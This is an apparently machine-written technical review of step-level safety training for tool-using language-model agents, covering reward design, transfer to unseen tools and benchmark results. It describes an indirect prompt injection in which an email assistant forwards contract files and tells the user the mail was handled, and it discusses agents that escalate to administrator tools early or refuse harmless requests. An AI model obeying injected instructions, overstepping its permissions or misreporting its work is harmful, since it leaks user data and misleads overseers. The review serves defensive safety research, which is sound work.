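# Generalization of step-level safety training to unseen tools, environments and prompt injection

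## What step-level safety training is and how transfer is measured

Step-level safety training trains language-model agents by giving each action a safety score, separate from the score for finishing the task. An agent is a language model, like those behind chat assistants, connected to tools such as a mail client, file system or web browser, which it operates by writing calls that other software executes. Developers usually train an agent on a fixed set of tools and simulated tasks, and users then connect it to tools outside that set. With the new tools, the agent may keep its skill but lose its caution, or the reverse, so the two need separate measurements.

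The concern is greater for agents than for chatbots. In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that an attack that makes a chatbot write something misleading can make a tool-using agent run unauthorised code or leak data.

### An email assistant and a hidden instruction

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to go through the morning's mail and answer an accountant's question about an invoice. One message, from a stranger, contains invisible instructions for any assistant that reads it to forward the files in the "Contracts" folder to an outside address. The assistant lists the inbox, opens the new messages, forwards the files, drafts a correct reply to the accountant, and tells the user that it has dealt with the mail.

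This kind of attack is called an indirect prompt injection because it places hostile instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output. Qi and colleagues cite a closely related real-world vulnerability, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Before it was patched, a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

A step is one cycle in which the agent reads its history, acts (usually by calling a tool) and receives the result, which is added to the history. Many papers call this a "turn". A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. The assistant's trajectory above has five steps.

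A trajectory-level reward is one score shared by all the steps in a trajectory. If a program scores the assistant by comparing the accountant's reply with the invoice, the trajectory gets full marks because the leak did not change the reply. A step-level safety reward scores each action separately, here 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, so the −1 marks the step where the leak happened. The same problem occurs in robotics. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot arms, counts "safe success" separately from success because an arm can finish its task and still knock into something on the way.

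If we subtract a penalty for the leak from the single score, the assistant's total is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for an assistant that leaked nothing and never answered the accountant. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "terminal" reward (final outcome only), a "delayed" reward (everything added up and given at the end) and a "per-turn" reward (given for each step as it happens). Delayed and per-turn rewards have the same total, but the delayed reward doesn't record how much each action contributed.

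Some methods use no reward. In supervised training, the model imitates example trajectories in which the agent behaves safely. A safety judge is a separate model that rates a proposed action before the agent executes it, and it can protect the agent without retraining. Both can operate on single steps, but a result from one type of method is weak evidence about the other types.

### Putting a limit on expected harm

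Researchers in safe reinforcement learning (training by trial, where higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely) usually keep harm out of the task reward and count it separately, as a safety cost. Their standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. The agent's policy $\pi$, meaning its probabilities for each action given the history, should solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

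Here $s_t$ is the history at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the task reward, $c$ the safety cost and $d$ the budget. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training tasks and the randomness of the agent and its tools. Most versions also discount later steps, but this doesn't affect what follows. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) formulate the same problem for ordinary language models, treating each token (a word fragment) as an action and setting a separate budget for each type of harm. For an agent, it is more natural to treat a whole tool call as one action.

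The budget $d$ is easiest to interpret when the cost is binary. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) sets the cost to 1 when a trajectory violates a rule and 0 otherwise, so $d$ limits the violation rate. With $d = 0.01$, the email assistant may leak files in one trajectory out of a hundred on average. *Saute RL* (2022) warns that a system that is safe on average can still be very unsafe. An assistant meets this budget whether it leaks at random in one task out of a hundred or always leaks for one user in a hundred and never for the rest.

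To solve the problem, trainers fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which gives the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the expected task reward and the expected safety cost. Training alternates between two updates. With $\lambda$ held still, the policy moves to raise $\mathcal{L}$. Then the multiplier moves according to the cost $\hat{J}_C$ that the trainers have just measured:

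$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big).$$

When measured cost exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and $\lambda$ grows, so the next policy update penalizes each unit of harm more heavily. When cost is under budget, $\lambda$ shrinks and the task counts for more. *SafeDojo* uses $d = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.05$, so a batch with an average cost of 0.5 adds 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 to the multiplier, and a batch averaging 0.1 subtracts 0.005. The penalty therefore builds up over many batches. A fixed penalty weight is simpler, but developers have to guess it in advance.

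This scheme is not inherently step-level. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which applied it to chat models, applies the cost once, at the last token of a response. *SafeDojo* predicts a collision probability for every control step but then averages the 16 highest into a single cost for the trajectory. A study can therefore have per-step safety labels and still train on a trajectory-level signal. Checking for this requires tracing how the cost is assigned to the tokens being trained.

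### Which tokens receive the credit

A training update raises or lowers the probability of each token the model wrote, and the number that sets the direction and the size of the change is the advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method of *DeepSeekMath* (2024), computes the advantage by comparison. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task, attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, and

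$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

In the basic version every token in attempt $i$ receives the same $A_i$, whichever step it belongs to.

Wei and colleagues derive a per-turn variant. They normalise the reward of each intermediate step $l$ across the group, giving $A^I_{i,l}$, normalise the final outcome in the same way, giving $A^O_i$, and for step $k$ of $K$ add up what comes from that step onward:

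$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{\,l-k} A^I_{i,l} + \alpha^{\,K-k} A^O_i ,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 discounting later events. All tokens within step $k$ receive $A_{i,k}$, and the tokens of other steps receive their own values.

An invented example shows the difference. The email assistant makes four attempts of five steps each. Only attempts 1 and 2 answer the accountant correctly, and only attempt 1 forwards the files, at its third step. The table gives the advantage each step of attempt 1 receives, with a penalty of 1 for the leak and $\alpha = 0.5$.

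| Step of attempt 1 | Task score only | One score, leak penalty included | Per-turn credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the inbox | +1.00 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
| Opens the messages | +1.00 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| Forwards the files | +1.00 | −0.58 | −1.48 |
| Drafts a correct reply | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.50 |
| Reports to the user | +1.00 | −0.58 | +1.00 |

With the task score alone, training reinforces the leak as strongly as the correct reply. Including the penalty in the single score makes training discourage the leak, but it penalizes the reply to the accountant equally. Averaging over many groups reduces this problem because other attempts containing a good reply earn positive advantages, so a shared score that includes the harm is more noisy than wrong. Averaging can't fix the task-only column, because that score omits the harm. Under per-turn credit, the leak gets the largest penalty and the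 reply keeps a positive value. Opening the messages is still partly penalized because the formula counts later penalties against earlier steps.

Finer credit can improve task skill substantially. Wei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer trivia questions in two steps, a search and then an answer. Exact-match accuracy was 0.50 with per-turn credit and 0.33 when they merged the same rewards into one score. The experiment included no safety reward. The method also takes a lot of compute because it samples a fresh set of actions at every step, so four samples over five steps already mean $4^4 = 256$ trajectories. Every attempt must also have the same number of steps.

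Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, use a form that needs less computation and compares ordinary attempts at the same step position, as the table above does. They trained customer-service agents and found that plausible per-step rewards can backfire. With a reward scheme that included a small bonus for every look-up call, their larger model had a 54% pass rate on airline tasks, against 68% with outcome rewards alone, though they attribute about 70% of that gap to a different learning rate. In failing attempts, the negative outcome advantage outweighed the bonus, so training discouraged the look-ups it was supposed to encourage.

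Safety training with any of these formulas teaches the model nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that GRPO's advantages are all zero in this case. If all four attempts forward the files, the model can't learn that forwarding is worse, because there is no other behaviour to compare it with. If the cost were normalised on its own, the multiplier $\lambda$ would keep rising but have no effect, because the cost advantages it multiplies would all be zero.

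Girgis and colleagues found a problem with combining GRPO with a multiplier. If the trainer adds up the reward and weighted costs before normalising, they are all divided by the same standard deviation, so raising the multiplier on one constraint also changes the effective weight on the task and on the other constraints. Girgis and colleagues instead normalise each component separately and then combine the results. This enforced the constraints more steadily in a gridworld, a driving simulation and a mathematics task, none of which involves an agent calling unfamiliar software.

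A method's name doesn't reliably identify its formula. Wei and colleagues call their per-turn variant MT-GRPO, while *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) uses the same name for a method that gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage.

### The limit holds only where training measured it

The constraint $J_C(\pi) \le d$ bounds an average over the training tasks. If the email assistant leaks in 1% of training trajectories, that rate holds for the inboxes, tools and hidden instructions used in training, and it implies no particular rate for a bank's payment system. The multiplier does not help, because it exists only during training, and afterwards nothing in the agent measures cost against the budget. Girgis and colleagues state explicitly that their method is for environments whose distribution stays fixed.

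The clearest demonstration that meeting a safety constraint in training does not guarantee meeting it elsewhere is *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026). It trained eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients, then tested them on patients with different metabolisms. Policies that met their safety limits on the training patients frequently broke them on the new ones, across diabetes types and age groups. A run-time check that predicts each patient's blood glucose and steers the policy away from dangerous recommendations partly made up for this. For two of the stronger algorithms, it improved the share of time spent in the healthy glucose range by 13–14%. These policies are small controllers that read fourteen numbers, and a language model brings far more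 prior knowledge to a new setting, so its failures need not be the same size, but the lack of a guarantee applies to it too.

In a milder case, *SafeDojo* trained with obstacles close to the target object and tested with obstacles farther away but in the arm's path. On the training arrangement, its rate of safe successes was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing method. On the new arrangement, the paper claims only that its method is competitive with the best method that learns without a predictive model of the world.

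### What can be new at test time

"Out-of-distribution" means only that the test cases differ from the training cases, so the term is empty until somebody states how. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, sorts tests of tool use into in-distribution cases, new tasks, new tools and new environments. Safety needs a few more distinctions. For the email assistant, the following could each change while the rest stays put:

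- The tool names and schemas (the lists of arguments a call accepts). The function for sending mail has a new name and takes its recipients in another format.
- The environment. The assistant now works in a company chat system or a bank, where a harmful action looks different.
- The task. The mailbox is the same, but the user wants old messages deleted instead of answered.
- The horizon. The poisoned message turns up after forty steps instead of two, and each extra step is another chance to do harm.
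- The wording of the injection. In place of a blunt command there is a polite note that appears to come from the IT department.
- The attacker's goal. The hidden text asks for a change of payee on an invoice and leaves the files alone.

These changes are not equally hard to handle. An agent can cope with a renamed function mostly by reading its documentation, which the survey identifies as the basis of skill with unseen tools. To use the function safely, the agent must also recognize possible harms, such as a harmless-sounding "sync to shared link" function publishing a private folder. An agent could plausibly pass every test with renamed tools and still fail when the attacker's goal is new. Researchers often change several of these at once by moving to a different benchmark, so a rise in harm can't be attributed to any one change.

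Six benchmarks recur in this literature, and they differ most in where the danger comes from. In AgentHarm, a malicious user openly asks the agent for help with fraud, harassment or cybercrime that takes several tool calls. The score reflects whether the agent refuses and, if it doesn't, how much of the task it completes. In ToolEmu, the user means well but gives incomplete instructions. A language model simulates the tools, and another model rates whether the agent's carelessness would have caused harm. Agent-SafetyBench covers many types of risk across a broad set of environments, some arising from the request and some from the surroundings.

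The other three mainly test attacks by outsiders. AgentDojo provides working simulations of an office suite, a chat workspace, a bank and a travel agency. It plants injections in tool results and records whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. It is the closest of the six to the email example. InjecAgent is narrower. It gives the model a tool result that already contains the injection and checks whether the next call or two serve the attacker, by causing direct harm or stealing data. Agent Security Bench covers attacks through several entry points, including the user's prompt, tool outputs and the agent's stored memory.

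Agent-SafetyBench and Agent Security Bench are different benchmarks, but both are abbreviated "ASB". *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses "ASB" for Agent-SafetyBench, though elsewhere it often means Agent Security Bench. Scoring also varies between studies. Sha and colleagues trained their agents to ask the user for confirmation before risky calls, and they count such a request as a success on both Agent-SafetyBench and InjecAgent. This is reasonable, but it makes their figures not comparable with those of a study that counts only refusals.

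### The transfer gap and the retained gain

Write $h$ for the harmful-action rate, the share of steps (or of trajectories, where a study counts those) that contain a harmful action. The transfer gap is the out-of-distribution rate minus the in-distribution rate for the same trained agent:

$$\text{gap} = h^{\text{trained}}_{\text{out}} - h^{\text{trained}}_{\text{in}} .$$

The retained gain compares how much training lowered harm in the two places:

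$$\text{retained} = \frac{h^{\text{untrained}}_{\text{out}} - h^{\text{trained}}_{\text{out}}}{h^{\text{untrained}}_{\text{in}} - h^{\text{trained}}_{\text{in}}} .$$

In a hypothetical example, safety training cuts an agent's harmful-action rate from 40% to 10% on tests like its training cases, and from 50% to 35% on tests with unfamiliar tools. The transfer gap is the difference between the two rates after training, 35 − 10 = 25 percentage points. Training reduced the rate by 30 points on the familiar tests and 15 points with unfamiliar tools, so the agent retained half of the safety gain.

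The 25-point gap alone would overstate how much less training helped on the unfamiliar tools. The untrained agent was already 10 points worse on them (50% against 40%), so those tests are harder even without training. Only the other 15 points reflect training that helped less there. If the untrained rate on the unfamiliar tools had been 35%, the retained gain would be zero, because training would have done nothing outside its own distribution. If it had been 85%, training would have reduced the rate of harm on the unfamiliar tools by 50 points, more than on the familiar ones. The trained agent's rates would be the same in all three cases, so they can't show which one occurred.

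Published results, on safety and other topics, often don't show how much of an agent's training transfers. For example, Modecrua and colleagues report that an agent trained on airline tasks passed 32.0% of telecom tasks. By itself, that figure doesn't show whether the agent learned a great deal that carries over to telecom tasks or nothing that does.

The retained gain has its own weaknesses. Its value depends on whether reductions in harm are measured in percentage points or proportionally. Proportionally, training cut the invented agent's harmful-action rate by three quarters in familiar cases and by 30% in unfamiliar ones, so the retained share is 40% rather than 50%. If the untrained agent does harm in only 5% of the unfamiliar cases, its rate cannot fall by 30 points, and a low retained share is then little evidence about the training. An agent that declines every request has a harmful-action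 rate of zero everywhere and so "retains" its gain completely, which is why the rates need to be reported alongside the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes.

Small test sets make these estimates noisy. With 100 independent unfamiliar cases for each version of the agent, the fall from 50% to 35% has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 13.5 points. The true improvement could therefore be between 1.5 and 28.5 points, and the retained share could be between 5% and 95%, even if the 30-point gain on familiar cases were known exactly. The comparison also assumes that the two agents differ only in safety training and share the same model, instructions, tools and scoring, which is seldom true when the baseline comes from another paper.

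## Rewards on single actions: a clinical agent and a tool-permission agent

In two experiments from 2026, researchers trained language-model agents with a penalty that depends on one identifiable action, and measured each model before and after training. A clinical agent plays a general practitioner (GP) and must decide whether a patient needs a specialist. A tool-permission agent does office and IT tasks and can choose between ordinary tools and administrator tools. Training in both experiments still applies one score to the whole trajectory, so neither agent receives separate credit for each step.

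### A penalty for ending a consultation wrongly

In *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated clinic from 2,428 records of real GP visits that two senior physicians had checked. A language model plays the patient, who is sometimes impatient or forgetful. The agent has ten turns, in which it can ask a question, examine the patient, order a test, diagnose, treat or refer. Treating or referring ends the consultation, and after a diagnosis the agent can only treat. Software blocks actions that break this order in both training and testing, so the results don't show whether the agent would follow it unaided.

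The task reward is 5 for a correct diagnosis plus up to 3 for the treatment plan, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. The safety cost is 1 if the consultation ends the wrong way and 0 otherwise, so it is the same for treating a patient who needed a specialist as for referring one whom a GP could have managed, although Chen and colleagues regard missed referrals as the high-stakes error. The diagnostic cost is the price of the tests, with a budget averaging $100 per consultation. The task reward doesn't include anything for referring correctly, so the agent learns when to refer only from the safety cost.

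The training method is the constrained GRPO of Girgis and colleagues. For attempt $i$ at the same patient, the advantage is

$$A_i = Z_{R,i} - \lambda_{\text{safety}}\, Z_{\text{safety},i} - \lambda_{\text{tests}}\, Z_{\text{tests},i} ,$$

where each $Z$ is the attempt's reward or cost, normalised separately against the other attempts. Every step of the consultation receives this same $A_i$. Girgis and colleagues also designed their version for trajectory-level constraints, though they note that the analysis extends to single actions.

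In the original method, the weights on the reward and the costs always sum to one. For the clinical agent, Chen and colleagues instead keep the reward's weight at 1 and let the safety multiplier rise to a cap of 6, because a larger multiplier would destabilise training. They also set the safety budget to zero. The measured cost can't fall below zero, so the multiplier can only rise, and once it reaches 6 it acts as a fixed penalty weight.

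The safety signal can be strong in one group of attempts and absent in another. For example, if one of eight attempts at a patient who needs a specialist ends in referral and the other seven end in treatment, the normalised safety cost is −2.65 for the referral and +0.38 for each of the others. With the multiplier at 6, this adds 15.9 to the advantage of the referring attempt and subtracts 2.3 from each of the rest, which pushes the agent very strongly towards referral. If none of the eight refers, the safety penalty has no effect, because all the attempts cost the same. The untrained model referred only 10.4% of such patients. If that were its chance on every attempt, 42% of groups of eight would contain no referral, and the true share would be higher if some patients are harder to recognise than others. This may partly explain why the agent improved so little.

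### Fifteen more referrals caught, fourteen more made needlessly

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter open model, with constrained GRPO and with plain GRPO, which combines everything into one reward before normalising. The test set was a random fifth of the records, with 201 patients who needed a specialist and 284 whom a GP could manage. The patient counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

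| | Untrained | Plain GRPO | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Missed referrals (of 201) | 89.6% (180) | 83.6% (168) | 82.1% (165) |
| Needless referrals (of 284) | 21.1% (60) | 28.5% (81) | 26.1% (74) |
| Average spending on tests | $445 | $438 | $435 |

Constrained GRPO beat plain GRPO on both safety measures, with three fewer missed referrals (1.5 points) and seven fewer needless ones (2.4 points). With this many patients, each rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so both differences could easily be chance.

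Compared with the untrained model, the constrained agent caught 15 more patients who needed a specialist but needlessly referred 14 more who didn't. It had learned to refer more often, but there is little evidence that it had learned which patients to refer. By the published definitions, it referred 17.9% of the patients who needed a specialist and 26.1% of those who didn't, so patients who didn't need a referral were more likely to get one. This comparison is too harsh if the needless referrals include consultations that ran out of turns. In one successful case, both the untrained model and the constrained agent found a rectal mass in a patient with bloody stools. The untrained model diagnosed cancer and treated it in the clinic, while the constrained agent referred the patient at once.

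The agent exceeded both budgets, even on patients from the same records. It spent $435 on tests against a limit of $100, and about half its consultations ended wrongly against a limit of zero. Chen and colleagues tried several combinations of reward weights and multiplier caps for each method and reported the best, but did not state which patients they used to choose it. If they used the test patients, even these figures are somewhat optimistic.

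Much of the remaining error comes from the task's difficulty. GPT-5.4 missed 51.2% of required referrals and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 67.2%. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3%, but it needlessly referred 71.8% of the patients a GP could manage. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the labels also follow the referral norms of particular institutions, so some decisions counted as missed referrals might be acceptable elsewhere. This would complicate any transfer test in another health system, because the correct action could change along with the patients.

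These agents have not been tested outside their training setting. The test patients come from the same collection of records, and the agents have the same six actions and face the same simulated patient personalities. The closest result is for DoctorAgent-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained in a simpler clinic where it could only ask questions and diagnose. With all six actions available, it diagnosed 41.0% of cases correctly, compared with 40.4% for untrained Qwen2.5, and missed 89.1% of required referrals. It spent over a third of its turns repeating questions. This suggests that skill learned with a narrow set of actions can fail to carry over to a wider one. However, its original training had no safety constraint, so the result doesn't show whether caution transfers.

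### A reward for trying ordinary tools first

Suppose a user asks the tool-permission agent to change an employee's reporting manager. Three tools make the change through the normal personnel system, with its checks and audit log. Three more powerful tools can also do it, for instance by writing directly to the database or by using master credentials to update every company directory. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines over-privileged tool selection as using one of the powerful tools when an ordinary one would do.

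Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios of this form in eight domains, from healthcare to cloud infrastructure. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error and a second call succeeds, while the powerful tools work immediately. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a powerful tool within five turns and before it has tried all three ordinary ones. The errors cause most of this use of powerful tools. When Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) removed the errors in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, untrained Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1% of scenarios.

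Yang and colleagues first trained three small Qwen3 models to imitate 1,994 trajectories in which a much larger model compares the tools' permissions and retries after errors. They then trained the models with GRPO on 1,199 separate tasks, using the rewards below. The last column shows the advantages for a hypothetical group with one trajectory of each kind.

| Trajectory | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
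| Completes the task with ordinary tools only | 1 | +1.25 |
| Tries all three ordinary tools, then uses a powerful one | 0.3 | +0.28 |
| Gives up after one error | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Uses a powerful tool before trying all three | −1 | −1.53 |

Yang and colleagues add an adjustment for length and efficiency, between −0.6 and +0.1, to the base reward. They describe the strongest penalty as reserved for an agent that has tried no ordinary tool, but their formula gives a base reward of −1 whether the agent has tried none, one or two.

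The middle of the ranking is questionable. An agent that tries each ordinary tool once and then overrides the personnel system earns 0.3, while one that reports an error to the user and gives up earns 0.1. The second agent leaves the database unchanged, although it does not finish the task.

### The trained rates and what they leave out

After both stages, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool too early in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9% before training. The rate was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before acting. Yang and colleagues give no rate after supervised training alone, so the reward's contribution is unknown. They also tried GRPO on the reasoning model without the supervised stage, and the reward fell to nearly zero, apparently because the model rarely produced a successful trajectory to learn from.

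These reductions are large, but the measure doesn't count cases where the agent uses a powerful tool after each ordinary tool has failed once, even though a simple retry would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues showed how much escalation this can miss when they re-ran all 544 scenarios on untrained models. With no special instruction, Qwen3-8B escalated too early in 56.6% of scenarios. An instruction to prefer the least powerful tool reduced this to 29.8%, close to the trained rate, though the comparison is rough because the starting points differ. Yet the share of scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool at any point went from 70.4% to 71.7%, so the instruction had mostly postponed the escalation. The share of tasks it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 6.4% to 11.0%.

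The training reward gives 0.3 for this kind of postponed escalation, so the trained agents might have learned to do it as well. The near-saturated rewards that Yang and colleagues describe late in training suggest that they mostly didn't, because a postponed escalation receives far less than the maximum. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the trained agents used a powerful tool at any point, or how often the agents completed the 544 tasks, but they do report that the models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on separate tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool choice.

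The high training rewards also suggest that the agents behaved worse on the test scenarios than on the training ones. If 18.9% of training trajectories had escalated too early, at −1 each, the average reward could not have exceeded about 0.72, which is hard to call saturated. The rate of early escalation in training is missing, so the gap can't be calculated, and differences in how the model generated its answers might explain some of it.

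### New scenarios, but the same recipe

Yang and colleagues kept the training and test scenarios separate, so the agents were tested on new tasks. Each scenario has its own six tools, so many of the tool names were probably new too. But the training and test scenarios share the same design, in which one temporary error is followed by success. An agent could do well by learning that the second call always works, without weighing permissions. Yang and colleagues report no test on a domain or type of risk left out of training, and none in which the ordinary tools are insufficient and escalation is the right choice.

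They ran one real transfer test, using a different kind of training called AgentAlign, a supervised method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests over several steps. On AgentHarm, the benchmark of openly malicious users, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7% and raised its refusals from 21.6% to 85.8%. On ToolPrivBench, however, the model's rate of premature escalation rose from 50.4% to 60.7%, a difference too large to be sampling noise. For Ministral-8B, harmfulness fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, while premature escalation fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. A request to update a personnel record gives no reason to refuse, so learning to spot bad requests doesn't help a model choose between the tools. These results are for supervised refusal training, and a reward on tool choice might transfer differently.

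### How much room a trained agent leaves for a transfer test

The harm that remains on familiar cases is the baseline for any later test elsewhere, and it differs greatly between these two agents. The constrained clinical agent already misses 82.1% of required referrals. If it missed all of them at a new clinic, the transfer gap would be only 17.9 points, smaller than the 25-point gap of the hypothetical agent that kept half its safety gain. A small gap for the clinical agent would mean only that it had little caution to lose. Its gain over the untrained model was 7.5 points. If the untrained rate were the same at the new clinic, it would take roughly 590 patients in need of referral, for each version of the model, to tell whether half of that gain had survived or none.

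For Qwen3-8B on ToolPrivBench, the gain was 37.9 points, and under the same assumption about 50 unfamiliar scenarios per version would be enough. Evaluators would still need to measure the untrained rate separately for each kind of risk. Before training, Qwen3-8B escalated too early in 87.1% of scenarios where the powerful tool bypasses a safety check, but in only 37.4% of scenarios where the tool affects more users or systems than the task requires. An agent trained only on scenarios with overly broad effects and tested on safety-check bypasses could therefore show a gap of about 50 points even if training had changed nothing.

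## Training on one safety benchmark and testing on others: MOSAIC and RUBAS

Chen et al. and Yang et al. tested the safety of their trained agents only on the kind of task used in training. MOSAIC and RUBAS, which both introduced methods in 2026, trained agents on one collection of risky tasks and tested them on several benchmarks with other tools and attacks. Both methods take individual steps into account in some way, but still train on one reward for the whole trajectory.

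### A safety check at each step, one reward per trajectory

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a method from Microsoft Research that divides each step into a plan, an optional safety check and an action. The agent writes the check as a separate block of text, considering possible harm, irreversible effects, changes of permission and anything suspicious in the latest tool result. It then calls an ordinary tool, gives its final answer, or calls a refusal tool and states its reason. Refusing ends the trajectory.

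The agent, rather than an outside rule, determines when to check by writing the marker that opens the block, so training can make checks more or less frequent. Refusal is an action like any other tool call, so training can also change its probability directly, which a filter placed after the model can't do.

The reward comes from comparing attempts with each other. The agent attempts each training task four times. GPT-4o reads the trajectories in pairs, including the plans and checks, and picks the better one or declares a tie. An attempt earns 1 point per win and 0.5 per tie:

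$$r_{\text{align}}(\tau_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(\tau_i,\tau_j), \qquad P \in \{1,\ 0.5,\ 0\} .$$

With three opponents, the total is between 0 and 3. Correct formatting earns up to 2 more points, and turns longer than 400 tokens are penalized.

In a published example, the user asks about research on sound-wave therapy, and the agent can access a folder of files. The table gives the points for the four attempts and the resulting advantages if formatting and length are equal.

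| Attempt | Points | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a research file and summarises it | 2.5 | +1.26 |
| Refuses because the question needs a medical professional | 2.0 | +0.63 |
| Answers in general terms without using a tool | 1.0 | −0.63 |
| Lists frequency ranges from memory | 0.5 | −1.26 |

Under the judge's instructions, the agent should not refuse benign tasks, but GPT-4o ranked the refusal second. Training on this group of attempts would therefore make the agent somewhat more likely to refuse a harmless question.

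The agent decides at each step whether to check, act or refuse, but every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, as in basic GRPO. If the judge ranks an attempt with a late refusal above three attempts with no refusal, training also reinforces any harmful call made before the refusal.

### What was new to the MOSAIC agents

Agarwal and colleagues trained on Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a study of software safeguards for agents, classifies only 735 of the 2,000 as tasks that an agent can properly fulfil. In most of the others, the best outcome is presumably to refuse or to stop before finishing. According to *Agent-SafetyBench* (2024), most of the benchmark's cases that don't involve code need only common sense, so they offer little practice with the hazards of specialist tools.

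The trained agents were then tested on four other benchmarks without further training. AgentHarm involves openly malicious users, and Agent Security Bench involves injections. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) measures skill on ordinary tool-use tasks, and PrivacyLens measures whether an agent reveals private information while doing a task.

Agarwal and colleagues call these settings out-of-distribution, which is fair for the tools, tasks and scoring. But injections were not new to the agents, because Agent-SafetyBench contains both indirect injections and "direct" ones, which are placed in the user's prompt. Agent Security Bench therefore tests whether resistance carries over to new tools and wording, not how an agent handles its first injection. Each injection also bluntly orders the agent to obey it strictly and to use one named sensitive tool that the user's task never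 needs.

### Results by model

The table gives each rate before and after training. Phi-4 is a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking is the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: harm score | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| AgentHarm: harmful requests refused | 0.74 → 0.87 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
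| AgentHarm: benign requests refused | 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.43 → 0.19 |
| Direct injection success | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.29 | 0.19 → 0.28 |
| Indirect injection success | 0.40 → 0.33 | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.28 → 0.39 |
| Agent Security Bench: benign tasks completed | 0.90 → 0.84 | 0.44 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.91 |

Training worked best on Qwen2.5-7B, halving its harm score and reducing successful injections of both kinds. Most of the reduction in harm came from refusing more often. Among malicious tasks it didn't refuse, the harm score fell only from 0.58 to 0.52. Multiplying these scores by the share of tasks not refused suggests that extra refusals account for roughly nine tenths of that reduction.

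After MOSAIC training, Phi-4 became more harmful on every safety measure in the table but refused far fewer benign requests. Before training, the three models refused between 74% and 94% of harmful requests and between 13% and 43% of benign ones. Afterwards they refused 87–89% and 15–23%. Training on the judge's preferences seems to have moved all three towards a similar level of caution, which made Qwen2.5-7B safer and Phi-4 less safe. Agarwal and colleagues present Phi-4's result as a strength, arguing that MOSAIC adapts to each model's main weakness and doesn't push all models towards the same level of caution, but the refusal rates suggest nearly the opposite. Because MOSAIC raised one model's indirect-injection rate by 11 points, the results don't support a general claim of robustness.

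These changes appear to come from training. The untrained open models also wrote safety checks and could refuse, so they probably ran with the same instructions and refusal tool. By contrast, the baseline for GPT-4o and GPT-5 had no refusal tool, so their refusal rate was zero. Giving GPT-4o the instructions and the tool, without any training, cut indirect injection success from 0.67 to 0.27. Training did not produce a comparable drop in any of the open models. The claim that small trained models beat GPT-4o and GPT-5 holds only when the larger models lack the refusal tool.

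The ICML 2026 abstract of *Learning When to Act or Refuse* adds Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking to the tested models but gives the same headline figures.

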